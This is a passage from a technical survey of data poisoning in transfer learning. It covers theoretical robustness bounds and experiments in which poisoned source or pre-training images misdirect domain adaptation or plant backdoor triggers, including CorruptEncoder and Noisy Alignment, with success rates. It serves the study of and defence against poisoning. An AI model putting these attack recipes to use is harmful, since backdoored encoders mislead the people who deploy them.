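This works if q is below one half and the class of models has uniform convergence, which means that with enough data, training error is close to true error for every model in the class at once. The error above the best possible is then of order

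1/√(number of clean items) + q/√n

leaving out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the model class. The error goes to zero as the sources grow, and the learner does not need to know q. If the attacker can inspect all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt, the proof gives the fourth root of q in place of q, which Konstantinov and colleagues believe is an artefact of their method. For small q the rate is better than the 1/√n that an honest participant could achieve with its own data, so pooling data is worthwhile even if a few participants are malicious.

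In the mean example, two clean sources typically differ by only 0.014, so the team could set a cut-off of 0.05. A source shifted by 0.5 would fail, and one that just passed would bias the pooled mean by less than 0.02, about a tenth of the bias that the 25 target points allowed. However, if the attacker controls two of the three sources and shifts both by 0.5, those two agree with each other and the learner rejects the clean one.

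Merging the sources first makes robust learning impossible. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Kearns and Li for a single dataset in which an attacker can change each item with probability q. No algorithm can then guarantee an error below q/(1 − q), however much data it has. This equals ρ, the ratio of poisoned to clean data, so the upper bound of ρ for a single source cannot be improved in general. With several sources, the attacker is more restricted because the corrupted items are all in certain datasets. But a learner that ignores which source each item came from gains nothing from this restriction. For every such learner, there is a problem that has a perfect solution but on which the attacker has a more than 1 in 20 chance of causing an error above q/(8(1 − q)). If a third of the sources are corrupt, this threshold is 6.25%.

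Learning also unavoidably slows as the attacker controls more sources. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that any learner can face an error above q/(8n), again with a probability of more than 1 in 20, regardless of the number of sources. If the corrupted share stays the same, driving the error toward zero therefore requires larger sources, not just more of them. With a fifth of the sources corrupt (q = 0.2) and 100 items in each (n = 100), this lower bound is only 0.025%. The upper bound has q/√n where the lower bound has q/n, so the attack's true effect on error could lie anywhere between the two.

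### Using a source only for difficult cases

*Robust Transfer Learning with Unreliable Source Data* (Fan, Gao and Klusowski, 2023) covers the case of a single source and a small labelled target sample. The probability that an image with given features is, say, a stop sign can differ arbitrarily between source and target, so the best classifier for the source may be wrong on the target. The model does not include an attacker who edits data.

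Their method uses the target data to estimate the probability that a sign is a stop sign. If the estimate is at least τ away from ½, the method classifies the sign using that estimate. Otherwise, it uses a classifier trained on the source data. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting τ between 0.5/√n and 1/√n, where n is the size of the target sample. For 500 photographs, τ would be between 0.022 and 0.045, so even at the upper end the method would use the source classifier only when the estimate lay between about 0.455 and 0.545.

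This limits the damage because mistakes on borderline cases add little error. If a sign has a 52% chance of being a stop sign, answering "stop sign" is wrong 48% of the time and answering "not a stop sign" is wrong 52% of the time. A source that leads the model to the second answer therefore raises the error on such signs by only 4 percentage points.

How much the source can help depends on what Fan and colleagues call its ambiguity level, which measures how much error is at stake in borderline cases where the source gives a weak or misleading signal. For logistic regression with normally distributed features, this reduces to the angle Δ between the source and target coefficient vectors. The best achievable error above the minimum is then, up to constants and logarithms, the smaller of

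s log(d)/n_source + Δ² and s log(d)/n_target

where d is the number of features and s is the number that matter for the target. With 10 relevant features out of 100, a million source items and 500 target items, the source improves the rate if Δ is below about 17 degrees. At larger angles the method does about as well as the target data alone. More source data does not reduce Δ², just as it did not reduce the bias in the mean example.

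### Shared representations and many dimensions

Developers usually transfer an encoder rather than a finished classifier. Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, has the closest of these models to that situation. Each of K tasks is a linear regression with n examples and d input features. In the clean tasks, the coefficients are the product of a matrix A, which works like a linear encoder with r outputs, and a short task-specific vector. The encoders of different tasks may differ by up to h, measured as a distance between the subspaces they use. A share q of the tasks are outliers whose data can be anything.

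Their main method fits all the tasks together with a penalty for encoders that differ, and then lets each task move away from the joint solution if its own data strongly disagree. When the coefficients are of similar size in every task, the estimation error for a clean task is, up to logarithms, at most of order

r√(d/(nK)) + r/√n + h√r + q r^(3/2) √(d/n)

and never of higher order than √(d/n), the rate for learning each task separately. For joint learning to give a better rate, q has to be well below r^(−3/2). For an encoder with 10 outputs this is about 3%, far less than the one half that Konstantinov and colleagues can tolerate.

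Every method has an outlier term of at least order qr/√n, which is smaller than the one above by a factor of √(rd). Tian, Gu and Feng also give a faster method, based on singular value decomposition, that is optimal when there are no outliers. However, its outlier term is √(qr), which does not shrink as the tasks gain more data.

Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, explain much of the extra dependence on d. An attacker can again replace all the data in a share q of K tasks. The simplest case is estimating a d-dimensional mean. The authors prove that a broad family of penalties that pull the tasks towards a common centre has a worst-case error of at least order q√(d/n), while the known lower limit for the effect of contamination is only q/√n. The q√(d/n) bound also holds for any method that scores each task, rejects those with the worst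 scores and averages the rest. Examples are the pairwise filter of Konstantinov and colleagues and methods that measure each task's distance from a clean reference sample.

Distance alone is a poor way to detect corrupted sources when the data have many dimensions. Suppose the number of dimensions, d, is 900 and each of 400 sources has 10,000 points. The mean of a clean source is about √(900/10,000) = 0.3 from the true mean, but is off by only 0.01 in any one direction. An attacker can therefore shift a source by 0.3 in one direction without making its distance unusual. Doing this to a tenth of the sources moves the overall average by 0.03.

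A better defence is the filter of Tian, Li and Avella Medina. It finds the direction in which the source means vary most beyond what is expected, then removes sources at random, where those furthest out along it are the most likely to go, and repeats until the excess variation is gone. In this example the shifted sources stand out by 30 times the normal variation, and the filter cuts the contamination error to about 0.001, leaving constants and logarithms aside. No filter can reduce the ordinary sampling error, which is √(d/(nK)), or 0.015 here. Comparing the two rates shows that the filter makes a difference only if there are more than about 1/q² sources, or 100 when a tenth are corrupt, so a team with three sources would gain little.

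Tian, Li and Avella Medina also let the clean tasks differ from one another. If σ is the typical distance of a task's true mean from the average of all of them, every method faces an error in that average of at least order

√(d/(nK)) + σ√q + q/√n

The term σ√q does not depend on the amount of data, because the attacker can make corruption look like the ordinary differences between honest sources. With σ = 0.5 and a tenth of the sources corrupt (q = 0.1), it is about 0.16. For a single clean task, the error need not exceed √(d/n), since the model for that task can always be trained on the task's own data alone.

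### Assumptions that may fail in practice

All the results on several sources require the learner to know which source each item came from. Web data may not be divided into known sources, or an attacker may be able to create as many apparent sources as he likes. He can also add a few bad items to every source. Even if they make up only 0.1% of each, every source is corrupt, q is 1, and the guarantees that require a clean majority no longer apply. Zhang and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, whose documents appear at random positions in pre-training text.

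The methods of Konstantinov and Lampert and of Fan and colleagues need labelled target data that the attacker has not altered, which a team adapting a model without labels does not have. The pairwise filter needs no trusted sample, but it assumes that the clean sources match the target, and transfer learning normally starts from sources that don't. In the mean example, three clean sources could all have the same mean, 0.5 away from the target's.

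Several of these guarantees amount to doing no worse than training on the target data alone, up to constant and logarithmic factors. This is useful for a logistic regression with 100 features, but less so for the traffic-sign team, whose 500 photographs are too few to train a good network. The theorem of Tian, Gu and Feng also requires more examples per task than input features, and a single photograph has far more than 500 features.

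Large networks also make the discrepancy useless for choosing between sources. A network that can memorise its training data can be right on all 500 target photographs and wrong on every image in a source, so the measured discrepancy is close to its maximum for every source, clean or corrupt. Konstantinov and Lampert avoided this in their image experiment by training linear classifiers on 100 features computed with a network pre-trained on ImageNet. But their method then depends on a clean encoder, and an attacker who poisons pre-training data would target the encoder. The filter of Tian, Li and Avella Medina assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction near its minimum, an assumption that deep networks do not generally satisfy.

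Like the bound for a single source, these theorems do not rule out a backdoor. Comparing average losses on the trusted sample would not reveal one either. Poison in 0.1% of a source changes any classifier's error rate on that source by at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than the 1.3-point standard error of a 10% error rate measured on 500 photographs. The team would have to examine individual items instead.

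## Experiments that poison labelled source data for an unlabelled target

If the traffic-sign team has no labels for its own photographs, it can use unsupervised domain adaptation. The lower bound on target error shows that adaptation can fail even when training appears to succeed, but it does not show how much poison an attacker would need. Mehra and colleagues measured the amount needed for nine adaptation methods, using small sets of digit and office-object images.

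### How the methods align source and target

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) add a discriminator to the usual encoder and classifier. The discriminator takes a feature vector and guesses whether it came from a source image or a target image. Training improves the discriminator's guesses and at the same time changes the encoder to make them worse. The encoder and classifier together minimise

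source classification loss − λ × discriminator loss

where λ sets the importance of alignment. The discriminator receives no information about classes, so its loss does not show whether training has matched the right ones.

Conditional domain-adversarial networks (CDAN) reduce this problem by giving the discriminator the classifier's output as well as the features. If the model classifies an unlabelled photograph as a stop sign, training compares it mainly with source images that the model also classifies as stop signs. These predictions, called pseudo-labels, strengthen the match between classes even when the match is wrong.

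Maximum classifier discrepancy (MCD) uses two classifiers on top of one encoder instead of a separate discriminator, and trains both on the source labels. On target images, training alternates between changing the classifiers so that they disagree and changing the encoder so that the classifiers agree. Disagreement is a sign that a target image's features lie away from the source classes, and the encoder update moves them closer.

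Self-supervised alignment, or SSL, gives the encoder a second task that needs no human labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. The encoder learns this task on both domains, which tends to make its representations of them more similar.

### How poison misdirects the alignment

An attacker could add photographs of the target country's "no entry" signs to the source collection and label them "stop". To fit those labels, DANN's encoder has to give the photographs features close to those of real stop signs in the source. The team's unlabelled "no entry" photographs look much like the poisoned ones, so their features also move towards those of stop signs. Both parts of the loss can then be low while the model classifies "no entry" signs as "stop".

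CDAN resists small amounts of this poison because correct pseudo-labels keep the right classes together. Once the poison has changed enough pseudo-labels, the same feedback pulls the wrong classes together.

In MCD, both classifiers learn the attacker's labels for the poisoned target images, so they agree on those images and on similar unlabelled ones. MCD would otherwise have used their disagreement to move the target features. Mehra and colleagues plotted the features of ten digits and found twenty clusters after poisoning, compared with ten after clean training.

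With self-supervised learning (SSL), the rotation task pulls matching source and target classes together, but the classifier can't fit the false labels while the classes are aligned this way. Because training has to fit those labels to reduce the source error, the model ends up assigning the poison's labels to unlabelled target images.

### Results on digits

The digit experiments used four standard datasets: photographs of house numbers (SVHN), handwritten digits (MNIST), the same digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST_M) and digits scanned from post (USPS). The attacker gave each poisoned image the label of the next digit, so a one was labelled as a two.

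The poison budget was 10% of the target training set, although the abstract describes it as 10% poisoned data "in the source domain". The difference is small for the digit tasks, where the budget was between 8% and 11% of the clean source data. For SVHN to MNIST, the budget was 6,000 poisoned images, added to 73,257 clean ones.

Mehra and colleagues compared three kinds of poison with false labels: ordinary source images, ordinary target images, and watermarked images that blend the two. Each watermarked image is αt + (1 − α)s, where t is a target image and s is a similar source image of the same class. The weight α is small enough that a person sees only the source image. The table shows average accuracy on MNIST over five runs after training on SVHN.

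| Poison in the source set | DANN | CDAN | MCD | SSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.05% | 79.19% | 96.18% | 66.85% |
| Source images | 70.26% | 73.67% | 85.86% | 61.97% |
| Watermarked, 5% blend | 68.76% | 65.77% | 74.96% | 44.64% |
| Watermarked, 10% blend | 57.96% | 57.57% | 35.85% | 10.86% |
| Watermarked, 15% blend | 33.33% | 44.83% | 17.01% | 3.40% |
| Target images | 1.46% | 12.27% | 0.97% | 0.31% |

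Mislabelled source images had little effect, because the source set contained far more correct labels for the same kind of image. Across the four dataset pairs and four methods, the change in accuracy ranged from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about one. But even a modest fall can cancel the benefit of adaptation. DANN with mislabelled source images did no better on MNIST than a network trained on SVHN without adaptation, which scored 72.42%.

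Mislabelled target images reduced accuracy to between 0.31% and 12.27% in all 16 combinations. Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10%, so a score near zero means the model's errors are systematic. In the feature plots for DANN and CDAN, the target's ones lay beside the source's twos, consistent with the attacker's labels.

The watermarked images fall between these two extremes. At a 15% blend, a poisoned image is 85% source image, but MCD's accuracy fell to 17.01%, compared with 85.86% for unblended source images. No method was consistently the most robust. With MNIST as the source and USPS as the target, a 30% blend resulted in an accuracy of 88.67% for CDAN and 0.71% for MCD. With MNIST_M as the target, a 10% blend resulted in 7.37% for CDAN and 85.38% for MCD.

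The attack also worked with fewer poisoned images. The next table shows accuracy on USPS after training on 2,000 MNIST images plus mislabelled USPS images. The full target training set contained 1,800 images.

| Poisoned images | DANN | CDAN | MCD | SSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 94% | 90% | 89% |
| 36 (2%) | 64% | 91% | 23% | 66% |
| 72 (4%) | 28% | 90% | 2% | 31% |
| 108 (6%) | 7% | 43% | 3% | 21% |
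| 144 (8%) | 1% | 7% | 7% | 11% |
| 180 (10%) | 1% | 2% | 1% | 8% |

Thirty-six images are fewer than four per digit. CDAN's accuracy hardly changed until the poison budget passed 4% and then collapsed, which fits the pseudo-label explanation. The results varied with the direction of transfer. Mehra and colleagues write that 2% poison reduced target accuracy by at least 20% for every method except CDAN. But when USPS was the source and MNIST the target, DANN scored slightly higher with 2% poison than without it.

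Methods that work differently were not generally safer. DIRT-T, which also depends on pseudo-labels, fell from above 91% accuracy to below 5% on all four pairs. CyCADA, which first redraws the source images in the style of the target, fell only from 90.4% to 84.3% on SVHN to MNIST, but Mehra and colleagues gave it images that had already been redrawn using clean data. When they trained the redrawing network on poisoned data, it produced poor images, and they could not tell whether the poison or their training settings were responsible.

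### Is alignment the cause?

Some of this damage has a simpler explanation. In the attack with mislabelled target images, the poison is the only labelled target data the model receives. An ordinary classifier trained on 6,000 MNIST images, each labelled as the next digit, would learn those wrong labels even without a discriminator.

A small experiment by Mehra and colleagues supports this explanation. They used two crescents of points as the source classes and shifted both sideways to make the target. At the smallest shift, 10% poison reduced the accuracy of an ordinary classifier trained only on the source set from 99.6% to 53.2%, close to chance for two classes. Alignment reduced the effect of the false labels here, as accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 85.5% with DANN and from 100% to 87.1% with CDAN.

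For the digits, the paper gives the accuracy of an ordinary classifier on clean source data but not on poisoned source data, so how much alignment contributed to the damage is unclear. False labels alone probably do not explain all of it, because MCD scored 23% and CDAN 91% with the same 36 poisoned images. A developer may therefore be able to reduce the damage by choosing a better alignment method.

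The crescent experiments also test whether a larger gap between the domains helps the attacker, as Mehra and colleagues conclude. With 10% poison, accuracy was lowest at the largest shift, but clean accuracy was lower there too. The drop from clean accuracy grew steadily with the shift only for CDAN. For DANN it levelled off, and for MCD it was greatest at the middle shift.

### Results on office photographs

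Office-31 contains 4,110 pictures of 31 kinds of office object from three sources: Amazon product pages, a DSLR camera and a webcam. All the models started from an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet. The attacker labelled each poisoned image with the wrong class whose features were closest to it. The results for DANN are typical:

| Source → target | Clean | Mislabelled source images | Mislabelled target images |
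|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon → DSLR | 84.06% | 79.11% | 59.83% |
| Amazon → webcam | 85.41% | 83.98% | 63.18% |
| DSLR → Amazon | 64.67% | 44.31% | 17.58% |
| Webcam → Amazon | 66.77% | 43.35% | 19.82% |
| DSLR → webcam | 96.08% | 95.22% | 76.43% |
| Webcam → DSLR | 99.44% | 96.58% | 84.20% |

Mehra and colleagues attribute the milder damage to pre-training, since an encoder that already has useful features changes slowly. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training from that of the poison budget's size relative to the source. The Amazon set is about five times the size of either of the others, so a budget of 10% of the target was only about 2% of the source when Amazon was the source, and about 50% when Amazon was the target. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with and without pre-training on the same images.

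The unequal sizes also explain the main exception to the finding that mislabelled source images do little harm. With Amazon as the target, the poison was half as large as the clean source set, and mislabelled source images alone lowered DANN's accuracy by 20 to 23 percentage points. On the other four pairs, they lowered it by no more than 5 points.

The DSLR and webcam pictures are so similar that a model trained on either scored above 96% on the other without adaptation. Mislabelled target images lowered the scores of DANN, CDAN and two of their variants by 11 to 20 points on these pairs. Similar domains do not always limit the damage this much. Deep adaptation networks (DAN), an older method that compares summary statistics of the two sets of features, fell from 98.0% to 53.7% when DSLR was the source and webcam the target.

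The two variants, IW-DAN and IW-CDAN, reweight the classes to correct for differences in how common they are in the two domains. This gave little protection, because the attack changes which classes are matched across the domains, and reweighting doesn't correct that. With Amazon as the source and webcam as the target, IW-DAN's accuracy fell from 86.42% to 63.43%, almost the same result as DANN.

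### Poison with correct labels

A check of the labels would expose all the poison described so far. Mehra and colleagues therefore also tested a clean-label attack that aims at a single target image. It adapts the feature-collision idea from attacks on the target set. The attacker starts with correctly labelled images bᵢ from the wrong class and looks for altered versions uᵢ that minimise

Σ‖φ(t) − φ(uᵢ)‖²

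where t is the image to be misclassified and no pixel of uᵢ may differ from bᵢ by more than a fixed limit.

This is harder than poisoning a small target set for a fixed encoder because the developer trains a new encoder on the poisoned data. Features that match in the attacker's encoder may not match in the developer's, so the attacker prepared the poison using several networks with different random starting weights.

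The task was to tell threes from eights, with MNIST as the source and MNIST_M as the target. The attacker added 1% poison and aimed at 20 target images, one at a time, and each attack was tested on five newly trained models. When the permitted change was small, poison made from target images succeeded much more often than poison made from source images, because source images need larger changes to resemble a target image in feature space. The experiment shows that the attack can work on an easy two-class problem. However, the attacker knew which image to attack and prepared separate poison for each adaptation method, so the result is weak evidence of how well the attack would work if the attacker had to guess the image or the method.

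### Attacks with other objectives

Mislabelling ordinary source images is a crude source-only attack. An attacker who optimises the changes to the source data might do more damage, still without adding any target images to it.

*Indirect Invisible Poisoning Attacks on Domain Adaptation* (Wu and He, 2021) proposes I2Attack, an attack that alters only source examples. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning Under Distribution Shifts* (Wu, 2025) describes the attack's objective as maximising the "label-informed joint distribution discrepancy" between the original and poisoned source data, under several constraints. A joint distribution covers images and labels together. Suppose half the source images are stop signs with one kind of feature and half are "no entry" signs with another, and an attacker swaps the features of the two classes. The joint distribution is then completely different, but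 the overall distribution of features is the same, so a method that aligns only the latter detects no change.

Wu and He tested the attack on digit datasets, including SVHN and MNIST, and on Office-31. Mehra's group used the same benchmarks, so the two studies do not provide independent evidence about other kinds of data. An attacker who alters only source examples may still need to know something about the target. For example, an attacker who wants to keep the poisoned source close to the target needs target images to measure the distance.

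Importance weighting is an older form of adaptation, and it offers a different opening. It gives each source item x the weight

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

where p_T and p_S are the densities of target and source inputs. Source items that would be common in the target then count for more. This works if an input has the same correct label in both domains. A simple way to estimate the ratio is to train a logistic regression to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equally large sets, w(x) is the predicted probability that x is a target input, divided by the probability that it is a source input.

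Small errors in those probabilities can produce large errors in the weights. A predicted target probability of 0.90 gives a weight of 9, while 0.99 gives 99. The estimate uses no class labels, so poisoned examples could distort it even if their labels are correct.

Umer, Frederickson and Polikar (2018), in *Adversarial Poisoning of Importance Weighting in Domain Adaptation*, attacked this estimate by inserting points into the training data. An attacker with full access to the training data could dramatically compromise the weighting with a single point, and one with only partial access could still compromise it significantly. The tests used synthetic datasets and logistic regression, which has so few parameters that one extreme point can change its predictions everywhere. A deep network may not be as sensitive, so the one-point result may not hold for DANN or MCD.

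*Label-Free Poisoning Attack Against Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) uses pseudo-labels in place of the true target labels, which the attacker no longer needs, and creates poison that raises the model's error against them. Retraining gradually weakens the poison, so the objective includes a term to reduce the conflict between the attack and the developer's training. To save time, the attacker starts from training items that strongly influence the model. The authors report that the attack works against several deep adaptation methods and call their work the first analysis of these methods' vulnerability, although Mehra's group and Wu and He had both published attacks two years earlier.

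An attacker's pseudo-labels do not have to be very accurate. With clean data, DANN classified about 78% of target images correctly on SVHN to MNIST. If an attacker used these predictions as pseudo-labels and made the developer's model disagree with all of them, the model could be right on at most the other 22% of images. A real attack would not achieve complete disagreement, but hiding the target labels is still a weak defence.

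### Access to target images and the limits of old benchmarks

The most damaging attacks need images from the target domain, which is the main objection to treating them as a practical threat. The objection is weaker for a country's road signs, which anyone can photograph, than for scans from a particular hospital, which few people can obtain. Mehra's group also always measured the damage on the same domain its target images came from, so the results do not show whether poison made for one target would harm another.

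Target images can also be conspicuous. For example, handwritten digits stand out among house-number photographs, and a simple classifier could probably find them. Watermarking hides the target images from a human viewer but leaves their false labels in place.

The experiments also don't show how much poison an attacker would need in a very large source set, because none used a source set thousands of times larger than the poison. In the digit and office experiments with mislabelled poison, the smallest amounts of poison were about 2% of the source data. For the traffic-sign collection, 2% would be 20,000 photographs, 40 times as many as the team's own. If the damage depends instead on the amount of poison relative to the target set, 50 photographs might be enough.

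The benchmarks were also easy and the networks small, with only two convolutional layers in the encoder for most digit pairs. The nine adaptation methods date from 2015 to 2020, and some later methods do not use source data during adaptation. In this source-free setting, the developer receives a finished source model and adapts it to unlabelled target images. Mislabelled source images therefore cannot affect alignment directly, though they may already have affected the model. *AdaptGuard* (2023) reports that a backdoor from poisoned source data sometimes survives this process. Other work on newer settings studies attackers who corrupt target inputs. *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* (2024) examines such attacks on source-free adaptation, and *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) examines them on models that adapt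 while in use.

The objection does not affect the finding that several standard methods can train successfully by their own measures and still misclassify nearly every target image. One realistic dataset would be enough to show this, and Mehra and colleagues found several. They propose the attacks partly as a stress test of whether a method matches the right classes, which is useful whether or not a real attacker could obtain target images.

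The finding that mislabelled source images have little effect also holds, since that attack uses no target images. But it covers only the labelling rules tested and source sets much larger than the poison, and an optimised attack might do more damage. The size of the damage is the result least likely to carry over to other settings. The fall from 78% to 1% on MNIST does not predict the damage to a large pre-trained encoder adapted to road signs. The milder office results are a better guide only to the extent that the damage was milder because of pre-training rather than the smaller share of poison.

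## Experiments that poison the images used to pre-train vision models

When a developer pre-trains an encoder and later trains a classifier on clean, labelled target data, any effect of the poison must persist in the encoder. This makes the attack harder than in unsupervised domain adaptation.

In an early test, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) took 8,612 pictures of US road signs in three classes and added copies with a small trigger and a wrong label. One network, trained to give a random wrong label to signs with a yellow square, classified only 1.3% of triggered US signs correctly. The researchers then adapted a backdoored US network to five classes of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. They kept the convolutional layers as a fixed encoder and retrained the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures.

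| Swedish network adapted from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| An honestly trained US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| The backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The backdoor survived but was much weaker. A sticker hides part of the sign, which lowers accuracy by 2.5 points even in a network without the backdoor, so the backdoor itself accounts for 9 to 11 points of lost accuracy, depending on the comparison. The attacker could do more damage by editing the network before publishing it. Multiplying the weights that feed the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 lowered accuracy to 45.1% on Swedish signs with the trigger and 68.3% on those without it.

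The attacker in this experiment controlled the whole source dataset and ran the training. The result is good evidence that a learned response to a trigger can persist after a model is adapted to a new task, but it doesn't show how much poisoned data an outsider would have to plant.

### How contrastive pre-training works

Most later experiments removed labels from the pre-training data altogether. The usual method is contrastive learning, which repeats three steps:

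1. Make two altered views of a picture by cropping it at random, flipping it and changing its colours.
2. Run both views through the encoder to get two feature vectors.
3. Adjust the encoder so that the two vectors become more alike and, in some methods, less like those of other pictures.

In MoCo v2 and SimCLR, two common versions, the loss for a pair of views is

−log [ e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + Σ e^(sₖ/τ)) ]

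Here, s is the cosine similarity between the two views, each sₖ is the similarity between one of those views and a view of another picture, and τ is a constant. The loss falls as s rises and as the sₖ fall. BYOL and SimSiam use only the matching pairs.

Two views of a speed limit sign may show different parts of it in different colours, so the encoder has to find features that both share, such as the numerals or the red border. Pictures of the same kind of object therefore tend to get similar features, even though the encoder is trained without labels. A linear probe can then separate the classes using few labels.

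### Why poison works without labels

Self-supervised learning uses unlabelled pictures, so an attacker cannot poison it by changing labels. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Saha, Tejankar and colleagues instead pasted a small coloured patch onto pictures of one class and changed nothing else. In the traffic-sign case, an attacker might paste the patch onto pictures of speed limit signs in the neighbouring country's collection.

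Both views of a poisoned picture often contain the patch. Because the patch looks much the same wherever it appears, the encoder can easily give the two views similar features by detecting it. The patch appears only with speed limit signs, so the encoder also learns to place patched pictures near pictures of those signs. When the team trains a probe on its own clean photographs, the probe learns to label this region of feature space "speed limit". The encoder places a stop sign with the patch in the same region, so the probe labels it "speed limit" too, even though no patch appears in the target data.

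Several of Saha and colleagues' tests support this hypothesis. They counted false positives, meaning triggered pictures of other classes that the probe assigned to the attacker's class. With MoCo v2, poisoning raised the average from 23 to 461, but the count was only 52 when the patch could appear in just one of the two views. When they pasted the patch on random pictures from every class, using ten times as much poison, accuracy on triggered pictures was only 5 points lower than with a clean encoder. Poisoning barely affected two older methods that do not compare views, one based on reordering pieces of a picture and the other on predicting its rotation.

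Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, put the mechanism into a formula. Suppose the features of a triggered picture are a mixture of the picture's own features f(x) and the trigger's features f(r):

f(triggered x) = (1 − α)f(x) + αf(r)

The similarity between two views of this picture, with the second view marked by a plus sign, is then

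(1 − α)² f(x)·f(x⁺) + α² f(r)·f(r⁺) + α(1 − α)[f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺)]

The first two terms reward the encoder for recognising the picture and the trigger separately. The last term rewards it for mapping the trigger to features similar to those of the picture's class, which is the attacker's goal.

Under some further assumptions, Li and colleagues prove that the average similarity between triggered pictures and the attacker's class is at least α − ε/(2(1 − α)), where ε is a small number that depends on the encoder. If ε is 0.1, the bound is 0.4 at α = 0.5 and about 0.55 at α = 0.78, but at α = 0.99 it is below −1 and guarantees nothing. An overly strong trigger masks the features of the class. In their experiments, attack success likewise rose to 100% and then fell to zero as the trigger grew stronger in both training and testing. In a supervised model it stayed near 100%, because false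 labels tie the trigger directly to the class.

The target task also has to contain a suitable class. A probe can output only the labels it was built with, so if the team's task has no speed limit signs, a patch linked to them cannot produce that label, though it may produce the most similar one available. Li and colleagues tied a trigger to "truck" in the pre-training data and then adapted the encoder to a task without that class. Pictures with the trigger tended to be classified as "bus", "pickup truck" or "train". When Saha and colleagues targeted Rottweilers in the full ImageNet dataset, four of the five classes with the most false positives were other dog breeds. An attacker who does not know the target classes can therefore still cause errors, but has less control over which ones.

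### Patches and invisible triggers

Saha and colleagues pre-trained on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and patched about 650 pictures, or 0.5% of the pre-training set. The target task was to recognise the same 100 classes with a linear probe trained on 1% of the labels. The attack produced 461 false positives among about 4,950 test pictures outside the attacker's class, a success rate of roughly 9%. BYOL was more vulnerable, at about 29%. Success also varied widely with the class and the patch, and for BYOL it ranged from about 6% for "vacuum cleaner" to 74% for "gas mask". Accuracy on clean pictures did not fall with any of these methods.

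Increasing the probe's clean target data to 10% of the labels made it more accurate on ordinary images but also more vulnerable. Attack success rose to about 12% for MoCo v2 and 38% for BYOL. Extra labels sharpen the boundaries between classes, but because the encoder is frozen, they cannot move a triggered image out of the wrong region of feature space.

The attack needs a fair amount of poisoned data. Doubling the share of poisoned images from 0.5% to 1% raised the success rate for MoCo v2 to 34%, but at 0.05%, or about 65 images, the poisoned encoder was almost indistinguishable from a clean one.

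Random cropping often cuts a patch out of one or both views, which wastes some of the poison. Li and colleagues designed an attack, CTRL, that uses a repeating pattern invisible to people. It covers the whole picture, so every crop contains it. They poisoned 1% of the pre-training set, again with pictures from the attacker's class, and trained a small two-layer classifier on the resulting features. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, attack success was between 61.9% and 85.3%, depending on the pre-training method, with clean accuracy of 80% to 82%. On ImageNet-100, attack success was only 20.4% to 39.2%. Their abstract gives a success rate of at least 99%, but this required making the test-time pattern two and a half times as strong as in the main experiments.

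### Putting the trigger beside the object

Saha's patch attack and CTRL both add the trigger to images of the attacker's target class, so the encoder can match two views of the same image without using the trigger. If both views show part of a speed limit sign, for example, the encoder can match them by the sign alone.

*Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces CorruptEncoder, an attack that places the trigger and an object from the attacker's chosen class in separate parts of an unrelated background picture. Sometimes one random crop contains only the object and the other only the trigger, and the encoder can then make the two views similar only by giving the trigger the object's features. Saha's one-view test failed because both views still showed the object, so the encoder could match them without using the trigger.

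For crops of size s, let p₁(s) be the chance that one view shows only the object and p₂(s) the chance that the other shows only the trigger. The attacker wants a layout that maximizes the average of p₁(s)p₂(s) over all crop sizes. This average does not have to be high. If it were 4%, training on the picture 300 times with new crops each time would produce about 12 useful pairs.

CorruptEncoder needs only three pictures of the attacker's class, compared with the 650 used in the patch attack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of ImageNet-100, pre-trained with MoCo v2 and trained linear probes for four target tasks:

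| Target task | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, poisoned encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 100 classes | 69.3% | 69.6% | 96.2% |
| 100 other ImageNet classes | 60.8% | 61.2% | 89.9% |
| Breeds of pets | 55.8% | 56.9% | 72.1% |
| Flowers | 70.8% | 69.7% | 89% |

In a test of the mechanism, changing the cropping so that the two views always came from neighbouring regions cut the attack's success rate on the second task from 89.9% to 0.9%. Such crops rarely separate the object from the trigger.

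*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) addresses another weakness, which is that an image's own features can outweigh the trigger. A stop sign with a trigger added, for example, still looks like a stop sign. The Noisy Alignment attack therefore builds each poisoned image from a picture of the attacker's class and an unrelated picture that carries the trigger. When one crop falls on each of the two pictures, training teaches the encoder to ignore everything but the trigger in a picture that contains it.

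The geometry is simple. Split the features of a triggered picture into a part of length a that points towards the attacker's class and a part of length b at right angles to it. The cosine similarity to the class is

a / √(a² + b²)

so an attack can raise it by increasing a or by shrinking b. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving b raises it to 0.83 with no change in a. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier attacks worked only on the first part.

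The Noisy Alignment paper also tests the attack on ImageNet-100, with 0.5% of the images poisoned and a linear probe trained for the same 100 classes. The attack succeeded 84.8% of the time with MoCo v2, 71.4% with BYOL, 97.1% with SimSiam and 64.8% with SimCLR, and clean accuracy was between 66.5% and 79.2%. BadEncoder, which requires control of training, succeeded 94% to 98% of the time in the same test. On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment succeeded 72.6% to 85.6% of the time. The paper gives the poisoning rate there as 0.5% too, but about 2,500 images were poisoned, which is 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000.

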